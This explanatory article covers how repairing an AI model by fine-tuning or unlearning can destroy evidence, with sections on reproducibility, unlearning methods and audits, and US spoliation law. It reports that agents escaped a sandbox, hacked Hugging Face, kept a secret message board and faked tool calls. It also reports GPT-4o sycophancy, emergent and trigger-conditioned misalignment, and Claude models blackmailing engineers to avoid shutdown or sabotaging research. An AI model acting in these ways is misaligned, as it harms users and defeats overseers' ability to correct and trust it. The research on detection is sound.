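# Destroying evidence of AI misbehaviour by fine-tuning or unlearning a model

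## What investigators need from a model after an incident

If a developer changes an AI model after it has caused harm, it may become impossible to reproduce what the model did. Developers usually make such changes by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, or unlearning, which is further training or direct editing meant to remove particular knowledge, the influence of particular data, or a behaviour. They do both routinely, and often should after an incident. A chatbot that encourages self-harm, for example, needs fixing the same day. But courts, regulators and injured people may need the faulty model unchanged, as evidence of what happened. Spoliation is the legal term for losing, destroying or materially altering evidence that a party had a duty to keep, and repairing a model without keeping the original may qualify.

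### Weights, checkpoints and the deployed system

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a short word or a piece of one). The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that together with the model's code determine those probabilities. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, and developers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. A checkpoint is an ordinary set of files, and anyone who keeps it, with the code and suitable hardware, can run that version of the model again years later.

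A model's weights are only one part of the system that people use. The deployed system also includes a system prompt (standing instructions placed before every conversation), filters on inputs and outputs, tools such as a browser or a payment service, settings, and routing rules that decide which version of the model answers a request. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) borrows methods from aviation and industrial accident investigation and traces AI failures to any of these parts. In one of its cases, from May 2025, someone modified the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok, which then began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. An investigator with a perfect copy of Grok's weights but without that prompt would probably have found nothing wrong.

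A model's system prompt and surrounding software can greatly change how it behaves. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI then built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during such an evaluation. The company reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs inside the production ChatGPT software with its system prompt. Investigators who test only the model's weights could therefore blame a product for behaviour its users would almost never have encountered, or clear a product whose fault lay in the prompt.

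Even the software that serves a model affects how it performs. Identical open-weight models have performed differently at different hosting companies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) attributes this to differences in prompt templates, quantisation (storing the weights at lower numerical precision) and the programs that run the model.

When an incident involves an agent, which carries out many steps with tools, investigators need more than the right checkpoint. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 23 experts on what to record when someone attacks an agent. Their list includes message histories, reasoning text, everything the agent read from or wrote to memory, tool use, permissions, and traffic between sub-agents. The context, meaning all the text in front of the model at a given step, is the easiest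 evidence to lose. A malicious instruction hidden in a web page may be in the context only while the agent runs. If nobody stored it, the right checkpoint will behave normally when an investigator runs it.

### What counts as reproduction

Reproduction means getting the harmful behaviour again from the same system under the same conditions. That requires the same input, conversation history, memory and settings, and the same tools giving the same replies, over many runs. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), which sets out a replay protocol for AI agents in finance, adds to this list the rule for when the agent stops, the state of its environment, and both the settings the customer requested and those the provider received.

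If the agent used tools, investigators can either rerun it live or replay it with recorded tool replies. In a live rerun, the agent calls its tools again, so a different outcome may come from the model or from a change in what the tools return, such as an updated web page. A replay with recorded replies rules out changes in the tools, but it fails once the agent makes a call that the record doesn't cover, so the investigator needs to decide beforehand how to handle such calls.

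Some replay tools avoid the problem by not running the model at all. In *Chronicle* (2026), a system for testing fixes to agents, full replays of six recorded failures were identical across 20 repetitions and made no model calls. These replays help establish the sequence of events, but because they only play back a recording, they can't show whether the model would do the same thing again, or how often.

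### Why the same model gives different answers

Most variation in a model's answers to the same prompt is deliberate. The software picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero it should always pick the most likely token and so give the same answer every time, but in practice the answers often still vary.

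Rounding can make a model answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change the total. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1.0 gives about 1.008, but adding 0.0016 to 1.0 and then adding 0.0027 gives 1.0, because each small number is lost in rounding. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) traced such differences through to a model's text in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one run, the model gave "know" a 49.75% probability of being the next word and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that word on.

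In one test, four models ran at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size (the number of requests processed together). On a set of competition mathematics problems, one small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations, and its answers varied in length by about 9,000 tokens. Models that don't write out long reasoning varied by under 2 points. With 32-bit arithmetic, the reasoning model's variation on those problems disappeared.

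Batch size is a particular difficulty for investigators because it depends on other people's requests. A server groups requests that arrive together, and the size of the group can change the order in which numbers are added. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the company Thinking Machines Lab's conclusion that varying server load is the main reason hosted models give inconsistent answers. New chips, drivers and software libraries also change the arithmetic, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes, so a system's outputs can drift a little with no change to its weights.

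Engineers can remove this noise. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that gives exactly repeatable output, with an average slowdown of about 34%. An investigator who has the weights could use it to make new tests repeatable, but it would not reproduce the rounding of the original run, which depended on the batch being processed at the time.

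A model may misbehave in only some runs, so investigators need to estimate how often it does. If a model does something harmful once in a hundred runs, ten runs will all miss it about 90% of the time, so a few harmless answers are poor evidence that anyone altered the model. Reproducing the harmful behaviour even once is more informative, because it shows that the model is still capable of it.

### What developers change afterwards

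From the outside, the possible repairs look much alike: the system stops doing the thing. They differ in what happens to the weights.

| Change | Does it alter the weights? |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Yes |
| Unlearning | Yes, if it works by training or editing the model |
| New system prompt | No |
| New input or output filter | No |
| Model name pointed at another version | No, but different weights now answer |
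| New serving software or hardware | No, unless the operator also converts the weights to another precision |

Fine-tuning normally writes a new checkpoint and leaves the original in storage. The original is lost when someone overwrites it, deletes it, or lets an automatic clean-up do so. The act that matters to an investigator is therefore often a storage decision, perhaps made weeks after the training. Changes that leave the weights alone can also destroy evidence. If someone edits a system prompt in place and there is no version history, the earlier prompt is lost, and it may have caused the incident.

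### An honest repair: GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a quick repair. On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began sending out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt as a stopgap, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the affair.

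The problem came from training. OpenAI had added a reward signal (a score that makes some responses more likely) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked good alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

Outsiders could see little of this. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, and it was one of five major updates under the name GPT-4o in about a year. The public saw the system prompts from before and after the Sunday fix only because a well-known hacker had extracted them. Willison (2025) compared the two and found that the old one contained an instruction to "match the user's vibe". This seemed to be the cause, and an OpenAI employee had blamed the system message. OpenAI later confirmed that the phrase was not the cause, so anyone working from the prompts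 alone would have confidently drawn the wrong conclusion.

The dates also show that a model's name is not enough to identify the system behind it. In under a week, "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT referred to the older version, then the new weights with the first prompt, then the new weights with the patched prompt, then the older version again. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the rollback first and paying users got it later on 29 April. For some hours, therefore, two people typing the same question could reach different weights. An investigator would need the time and the type of account to tie a complaint from that day to a system.

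After the rollback, an outsider could test the restored version in ChatGPT, read the leaked prompts and collect conversations that users had saved. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, asked whether the rollback had fixed ChatGPT. Tests of the live service can address that question, but they can't establish what the withdrawn version would have told a particular user on 26 April.

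By any reasonable reading, this was an honest repair. OpenAI acted within days and admitted that some of its testers had thought the model felt slightly off before launch. The rollback did not itself destroy evidence, because it replaced one checkpoint with another and altered neither. OpenAI did not say in either post whether it kept the withdrawn checkpoint, but it wrote that it was still working to understand what had gone wrong, which would be hard to do without that checkpoint.

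### Repair, carelessness and concealment

If a developer fine-tunes a fault away and the old checkpoint then disappears, the files look the same whether the cause was honest repair, careless loss or deliberate destruction. In an honest repair, the developer changes the system to stop the harm and takes reasonable care of the original. In a careless loss, nobody thinks about evidence, and an engineer overwrites the file or a storage rule deletes it on schedule. In deliberate destruction, someone removes the behaviour or the original so that others cannot find it. To tell these apart, an investigator has to look beyond the model, at who knew of the incident and when, what they wrote to each other, and whether they followed their usual practice. Legally, it also matters whether a duty to preserve evidence had already begun.

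OpenAI both preserved and lost evidence in the Hugging Face incident. In a July update, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the internal research model that drove most of the attack, and closed it to researchers. This keeps the original model while removing the danger. Earlier that month, the security team had rebuilt a software server after an outage, and the rebuild wiped a message board that the agents had secretly set up on it. One internal team had noticed message-board activity in late May, but by OpenAI's account the leaders handling the July response did not know the board existed. If that account is right, poor communication led the security team to wipe the board by accident during a sensible security fix.

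A developer may sincerely want to protect users and also be glad to get rid of an embarrassing model, but stopping the harm rarely requires deleting the old checkpoint. There can be good reasons to delete it, such as private data inside it or the risk of theft. Still, the developer needs to explain why the original is missing, separately from why the model was repaired.

### Who holds what

The developer holds nearly everything that matters about the model, including checkpoints, training records, change logs and often the model's raw reasoning. A deployer is a business that builds a product on the developer's model through an API (a paid connection to the developer's servers). It has its own system prompt, filters, tools and logs, but normally has no copy of the weights and limited say over when they change. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, gives the typical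 engineer's complaint: "It worked yesterday, it fails today, and I cannot replay yesterday." Users have their conversations, account settings and a record of what they allowed an agent to access.

Developers keep these records for a limited time. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers the option of having nothing stored unless the law required it. If a harm surfaces after two months, the relevant logs may already have been deleted.

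Investigators depend on what others hand over. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, had unusually good access to the Hugging Face case, with six days on OpenAI's premises, about 1,300 agent transcripts and interviews with nine researchers. They still could not search OpenAI's systems directly or query the main model, which OpenAI told them was closed to its own researchers too. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and over 7% contained tool calls that the agents had faked. So even when a model is kept in storage, investigators can be unable to use it to reproduce the behaviour, and they also need to check the logs they use instead.

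If investigators arrive after fine-tuning or unlearning has removed a model's misbehaviour, their case depends on whether someone kept the original model, whether tests can detect the change, and whether the lost behaviour can still be recovered.

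## How further training suppresses a behaviour

How a developer removed a behaviour largely determines whether investigators can detect the removal or restore the behaviour. A developer cannot delete a behaviour from a model's weights like a paragraph from a document, because training spreads the effect of each example over billions of numbers that also serve other purposes. The developer must instead train a new model without whatever caused the behaviour, or keep training the existing one until the behaviour stops.

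### Training again without the data

Exact unlearning means training a new model from scratch without the unwanted examples (the forget set), using only the rest of the training data (the retain set). None of the new model's behaviour can therefore come from the forget set. But retraining is expensive, and *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) calls exact unlearning largely impractical at scale. The known shortcuts either work only for simple models or divide the data among separately trained parts. Dividing the data means that a deletion requires retraining only the affected parts, but it makes the whole system perform worse.

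Exact unlearning also needs a forget set, the training data to be left out, and there may not be one for a given behaviour. GPT-4o's flattery, for example, apparently came from a mix of training changes rather than a batch of bad documents. The nearest equivalent in such a case is to roll back to an earlier checkpoint.

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model to get roughly the model that retraining would have produced, using much less computation. It is hard to check whether a developer has achieved this. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) pointed out that two different datasets can lead to the same weights, so the weights alone can't prove that certain data played no part. The paper concluded that the only claim outsiders can audit is that the developer ran a particular procedure. An investigator checking a company's claim to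 have "unlearned" something therefore needs the training records as well as the resulting model.

### Making unwanted responses unlikely

In ordinary training, a developer gives a model a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, and adjusts the weights, written $\theta$, to make $y$ more likely. Gradient ascent does the reverse on the forget set $D_f$. As Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, set it out, training lowers this quantity:

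$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forget set. Gradient ascent is meant to undo the original training. However, the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so training keeps making large changes to the model even after the response has become vanishingly unlikely, and these changes damage its other abilities. Zhang and colleagues tried this on TOFU, a benchmark built from biographies of 200 fictitious authors. The model's general performance quickly dropped to zero and it began producing gibberish, which they called catastrophic collapse. Gradient ascent is still one of the most widely used methods, according to *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), but researchers often combine it with ordinary training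 on the retain set to limit the damage.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed as a remedy, eases off as the response becomes rarer. Training lowers:

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the original model, and $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how soon the push weakens. The added 1 stops the loss from falling below zero. If $r$ is the ratio of the new probability to the old, the push from each example equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. This multiplier starts at 1. With $\beta$ set to 1, it falls to about 0.18 when the response is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.02 at a hundredth. With $\beta$ close to zero, it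 barely falls, and the method is nearly the same as gradient ascent. In 2024, NPO-based methods were the first to give reasonable results on TOFU when removing half the data or more.

Fine-tuning and unlearning make particular responses unlikely, but may leave much of the internal computation behind those responses in place.

### Scrambling the model's internal representations

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a method that works inside the model, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). They wanted to remove hazardous knowledge, such as help with weapons. For every token, each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called a representation, which later layers use. RMU picks one layer and lowers:

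$$L_{\text{RMU}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert M_\theta(t)-c\,u\rVert^2\right]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert M_\theta(t)-M_{\text{ref}}(t)\rVert^2\right]$$

In this formula, $M_\theta(t)$ is the chosen layer's representation of token $t$ in the model under training, and $M_{\text{ref}}(t)$ is that layer's representation in a frozen copy of the original model. $L_x$ is the number of tokens in text $x$, and $D_r$ is the retain set. The vector $u$ is a random direction, fixed at the start, and $c$ sets how far along $u$ to push the representations. The double bars with the small 2 give the squared distance between two representations, and $\alpha$ sets how much the second half counts. The first half moves the representations of forget-set text towards a meaningless point, and the second keeps those of retain-set text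 close to where they were.

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) describes how, once a targeted concept appears in a prompt, RMU distorts the representations of all later tokens in it. The paper also found that RMU is highly sensitive to keywords, so an investigator who asks about the same subject using different words may get a different result. Developers can separately tune the layer, the strength and the set of weights to change, as *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) did, so two companies that both report using RMU may have made quite different edits.

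### Corrective fine-tuning and distillation

After an incident, a developer will probably use ordinary corrective fine-tuning. This pairs each prompt $x$ that resembles the one that went wrong with a good response $y'$, and trains the model to lower the usual loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y'\mid x)$. The bad response doesn't appear in this formula. It becomes rarer only because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so raising the probability of the good response leaves less for the others. If the good response rises from 60% to 99%, all the others together still have 1%. A developer can get a similar effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding good responses and penalising bad ones.

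Distillation trains a fresh model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. If the developer has already suppressed a behaviour in the teacher, the student learns from outputs that no longer show it. The student starts from random weights, so it doesn't inherit whatever the teacher's weights still contain. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tested this on language and arithmetic abilities, comparing the students with models whose developers had filtered the target material out of the training data from the start. Distillation made the removal harder to undo, but it took a lot of computation, because each student trained for as many steps as the original model's pretraining. A company that distilled a commercial model would have to run a major project, with logs and computing bills, and could hardly do it overnight.

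### Three standards of removal

People who say that a behaviour is gone may mean different things. The weakest standard, the behavioural one, is that the model no longer shows the behaviour in tests. Indistinguishability is stricter and means that nobody can tell the model from one that never learned the behaviour. Resistance to recovery means that the behaviour does not return when someone tries to bring it back, for example with unusual prompts or a little further training.

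A model that writes nonsense whenever a certain subject comes up might resist recovery very well, but it has obviously been altered. Since even a model that never learned a behaviour can be taught it, resistance to recovery has to mean that the behaviour returns no faster than such a model would learn it.

Users often only need the behaviour to stop. But this also frustrates an investigator, who needs the behaviour to appear to reproduce it. The investigator is better off if the repair only suppresses the behaviour than if it removes it more thoroughly, since there may still be evidence to find. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* reports that auditors could still detect traces of supposedly forgotten text, and that comparing a model from before and after unlearning can make it easier to work out what the developer wanted removed.

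### Two audits that seem to disagree

In a June 2026 audit, *Auditing Machine Unlearning*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues reported that unlearning by fine-tuning can work. A July audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues appears to contradict this, as it found that the method works badly.

Ye and colleagues based their audit on proof of ignorance, which tests whether a model still shows knowledge of the target data. The audit doesn't need a retrained model for comparison, a large collection of stand-in models or interference with the original training. They applied it to ten unlearning methods on six datasets, including skin-cancer images, news articles and photographs of house numbers. Methods based on retraining or fine-tuning could pass, even when the target data stayed in the original dataset. De-optimisation methods, which deliberately worsen the model's fit to the target data, failed and damaged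 performance. So did Fisher and Hessian methods, which use the curvature of the loss to estimate how each example affected the weights, and then subtract that effect. They failed even when they came with a formal certificate.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues measured something else. Their yardstick is a number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), borrowed from privacy research. Unlearning meets a given $\varepsilon$ if, for every set $S$ of possible resulting models,

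$$\Pr[\text{unlearned}\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\text{retrained}\in S]$$

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. At an $\varepsilon$ of 0, unlearning and retraining lead to the same models with the same probabilities. At 0.1, no outcome is more than about 1.1 times as likely under one as under the other. At 80, the permitted factor has 35 digits, which is no guarantee at all.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues estimated $\varepsilon$ with a guessing game on CIFAR-100, a standard set of labelled pictures. They set aside 4,500 training images and, in each run, trained a small classifier on a random half of them plus the retain set, then applied unlearning to that half. The auditor saw only the unlearned model's outputs, but knew the algorithms, the starting weights and the order of the data, and had 50 practice runs for calibration. For each of 3,000 of the images, the auditor had to guess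 whether the model had been trained on it and then unlearned it, or had never been trained on it. Random guessing would get about 1,500 right. From the average score over ten runs, they calculated a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ with 95% confidence. They repeated this with a small text model trained on Shakespeare.

| Method | Images, random split | Images, split largely by class | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
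| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Hessian method | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |

The fine-tuned classifier shows that a method can meet, or nearly meet, the behavioural standard and still fail indistinguishability. With the random split, it correctly labelled about 59% of the unlearned images, compared with 53% of new images and 93% of the retained training images. Someone checking accuracy would conclude that it had forgotten most of what it had learned about the unlearned images. But the auditor could distinguish those images from new ones well enough to put $\varepsilon$ above 80.

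Ye and colleagues tested whether the model still shows knowledge of the data, while Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested whether a very well-informed observer could tell an unlearned model from a retrained one. Fine-tuning can pass one test and fail the other, so the two audits are compatible. Both found that Hessian methods fail. In the July audit, the method's certificate assumed a convex loss (roughly, one with a single valley), which a neural network doesn't have.

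A low score in the July audit is weaker evidence than a high one. Model clipping, a certified method that adds noise while keeping the weights within a fixed range, scored about zero even at an $\varepsilon$ of 100,000. An $\varepsilon$ that large provides no meaningful guarantee, so the audit may have lacked the power to detect a failure. The scores also depend heavily on the task. Gradient ascent scored about 80 on images but 0.17 on Shakespeare.

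Few investigators could run the July audit on a commercial language model. It requires about 60 rounds of training and unlearning for each method, and it evaluates a procedure, whereas an investigator usually has to assess one particular model. The June audit is more practical, and the paper on it reports that it extends to large language models, but a pass means only that the knowledge no longer shows.

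Even a developer acting in good faith may struggle to prove that its model unlearned something. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tested eleven methods and found that none combined good forgetting, preserved performance, low leakage of private information and a result that outsiders could verify. Its test of verifiability compares the unlearned model with the original, so a developer that deletes the original can no longer use this test to prove its claim. Relying on the developer's word is risky because, as *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost* (Tang, Joshi and Kundu, 2026) notes, a dishonest owner can falsify evidence of unlearning.

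### Removing a behaviour rather than a fact

Most unlearning research concerns facts and documents. An incident investigation more often concerns a tendency, such as encouraging self-harm or deceiving an operator, which a model can express in countless different sentences. In an early study, *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues found that practical unlearning methods did not remove the effects of training examples planted to implant unwanted behaviour.

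Much of the newer evidence comes from studies of emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large.

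*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) looks for the cause of the misbehaviour inside the model. The researchers found a pattern of activity, which they named the toxic persona, that also responds strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made a normal GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned versions. They think training on bad code strengthens a persona already present from pretraining, because such a character would write bad code, and that the model then takes on the character's other traits too.

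After only 35 training steps on secure code, roughly 120 examples, the model's misalignment score fell to 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer. The same number of steps on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced it to 0.5%. By the end of the longer runs, however, the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the original subject does more to reverse the original fine-tuning, while training on another subject mainly stops the misbehaviour from spreading.

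Others have since repeated the basic result and questioned it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found low rates of misalignment after most repairs in three smaller open models, whatever data had caused the problem. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw an open model recover after about 40 examples of good financial advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. This doesn't overturn OpenAI's result, which came from a different model and different data, but it does make a figure like 120 examples a poor guide to how much training a real repair needs.

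A repaired model may still misbehave in certain settings, which is a bigger problem for investigators. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) took GPT-4o models fine-tuned on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a system prompt told them to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code training, misaligned answers were about ten times as frequent, at 0.41%. GPT-4o without any of this fine-tuning gave none.

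That is still a low rate, about ten answers in 2,400. An investigator who guessed the right prompt and drew 200 answers would see no misbehaviour about 44% of the time. The contrast was much larger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in a single round of training. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions and 22.3% of the time with the Python prompt.

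### Fixing the symptom

Anthropic has described the same difficulty in its own commercial models. In tests using fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first generated thousands of similar scenarios and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. The average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

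Training on cases like those three tests did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered other situations. Anyone who looked only at the three tests would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on similar cases, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models.

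Kutasov and colleagues think the cause was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of it had consisted of ordinary chat, so when Claude had tools and faced a dilemma, it reverted to patterns from pretraining, including stories about badly behaved AIs. Training on blackmail scenarios fills part of that gap. A very different dataset, in which users face an ethical dilemma and Claude advises them, matched the best results on the three tests with about 1/28 as much data, and did better on the wider audit.

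A targeted fix can therefore remove the behaviour under investigation and leave its cause in place. A developer can make such a fix in good faith, because someone under pressure to stop a harm will naturally train on the case that caused it. Kutasov and colleagues consider narrow training sensible for a narrow fault, such as one particular trick for getting round a model's safeguards. But they warn that training on test-like cases can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment" without reducing misalignment much in general. A repaired model's harmless answer to the incident prompt is therefore weak evidence about what was wrong with the original. An investigator will learn more by asking for the repair data and testing the model in related situations that those data don't cover.

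## When altering a model counts as destroying evidence in US law

No court appears to have ruled on whether fine-tuning or unlearning a model destroys evidence. Disputes over preserving AI records have so far concerned prompts, outputs and chat logs. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) describes one example, a federal court's May 2025 order that OpenAI keep ChatGPT logs. In August 2026 the law firm McGuireWoods wrote on its blog, Subject to Inquiry, that courts did not yet seem to have considered what steps are reasonable for preserving AI material. K&L Gates' *Litigation Minute* (2026) predicts that courts will apply the principles they already use for other technologies. Those principles come from cases about objects such as a crashed car, a broken ladder and a truck's computer.

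A federal judge would start with Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which since 2015 has governed the loss of electronically stored information. The e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)* reprints it with the notes of the committee that drafted it. The judge works through these questions in order:

1. Did the party have a duty to preserve the information?
2. Did the party lose it by failing to take reasonable steps?
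3. Is it impossible to restore or replace the information through further discovery (the process in which each side obtains evidence from the other and from outsiders)?
4. Did the loss prejudice another party, meaning that it damaged that party's ability to make its case? If so, part (e)(1) allows measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice".
5. Did the party act with "intent to deprive another party of the information's use in the litigation"? Only then does part (e)(2) allow the severest sanctions. These include an adverse inference, which is a court's conclusion, or instruction to a jury, that the missing evidence would have hurt the party who lost it.

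If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, the judge can't order either kind of measure under this rule.

### When the duty begins

The duty to preserve evidence comes from earlier court decisions, not from Rule 37(e) itself. It begins once a party should reasonably expect litigation, which may be long before anyone sues. Kilpatrick Townsend's *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs* lists typical triggers, including a subpoena, a formal investigation order, or a potential claim that the company should have noticed.

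A serious accident may be enough to create a duty to preserve evidence. K&L Gates' *Barry v. Big M Transp. Inc* (2017) summarises a case in which a court found spoliation because a trucking company knew of a severe crash but failed to preserve data from the truck's electronic control module, an onboard computer. An AI developer seems to be in much the same position, at least once it hears of a death that a family blames on its chatbot.

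A general fault is harder to judge. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, it had reason to think the model was behaving badly, but not necessarily reason to expect a lawsuit. A court would want to know which complaints the company had received by then. In its notes, the committee warns judges against hindsight, because early events often give only a vague idea of the lawsuit to come.

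People have since sued over GPT-4o. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. These are state cases, so California's rules on lost evidence apply instead of Rule 37(e).

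### What a party has to keep

The duty to preserve evidence covers information relevant to the expected dispute. For an AI incident, that would normally include the logs and the whole deployed system as it stood at the time, not just the weights.

*Keithley v. Homestore.com*, a patent case, is the closest precedent for software. The defendants had not kept earlier versions of their source code. K&L Gates' *Magistrate Judge Imposes Monetary Sanctions and Recommends Adverse Inference Instruction* (2008) reports that the magistrate judge found they had no written policy for litigation holds (instructions to stop deleting relevant material) and had not sent employees "even a single e-mail notice". The judge ordered them to pay money and recommended an adverse inference. The trial court upheld the payment, but the recommendation no longer mattered because the court had already decided the case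 in the defendants' favour without a trial. Plaintiffs today could cite *Keithley* to show that old versions of software are evidence, but they couldn't rely on it for an adverse inference, because the magistrate judge found recklessness, which since 2015 has not been enough for electronic information.

McGuireWoods points out that a party's duty to preserve evidence can extend to data it has a contractual right or practical ability to obtain. A business that builds on another company's model may therefore have to ask the developer to suspend deletion of its logs. It may also have to warn the other side about evidence it can't control, as Judge Niemeyer explained in *Silvestri v. General Motors Corporation* (2001).

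Mark Silvestri crashed a borrowed Chevrolet in November 1994, and its airbag did not inflate. His lawyer hired two experts to inspect the car, and one of them advised that General Motors needed to see it. The car stayed unrepaired for more than three months, but nobody told the company. The owner's insurer then sold it to a firm that repaired and resold it. General Motors learned of the crash when Silvestri sued, almost three years after it happened, and eventually found the car in Quebec.

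The court dismissed Silvestri's claim, and the appeals court agreed. He had neither owned the car nor repaired it, but he should have told General Motors about it before it was repaired. By the same reasoning, a business that expects a lawsuit over a chatbot should ask the developer in writing to keep the relevant version, and tell its opponent if the developer plans to retire that version.

In *Silvestri*, Niemeyer defined spoliation to include the "material alteration" of evidence, and wrote that the repair had destroyed the evidence, although the body shop was only doing its ordinary work. Fine-tuning that overwrites the only copy of a model fits this description closely.

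### Are weights data or a physical product?

Rule 37(e) applies only to electronically stored information. Weights are numbers in computer files, so they almost certainly qualify. Rule 34, which governs what parties can demand from each other, covers data "stored in any medium", and the court in *Barry* applied Rule 37(e) to data from inside a truck.

Courts are less settled on the separate question of whether an AI system is a product under product liability law. Weil's *Litigation Trends 2025* says courts typically treat AI as a service because software is intangible. In *Garcia*, a more recent case about the Character AI chatbot, the court accepted that the chatbot may be a product, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). But a judge could treat a chatbot as a product when deciding who must pay for an injury and still treat its weights as electronic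 information when deciding what happens if somebody loses them.

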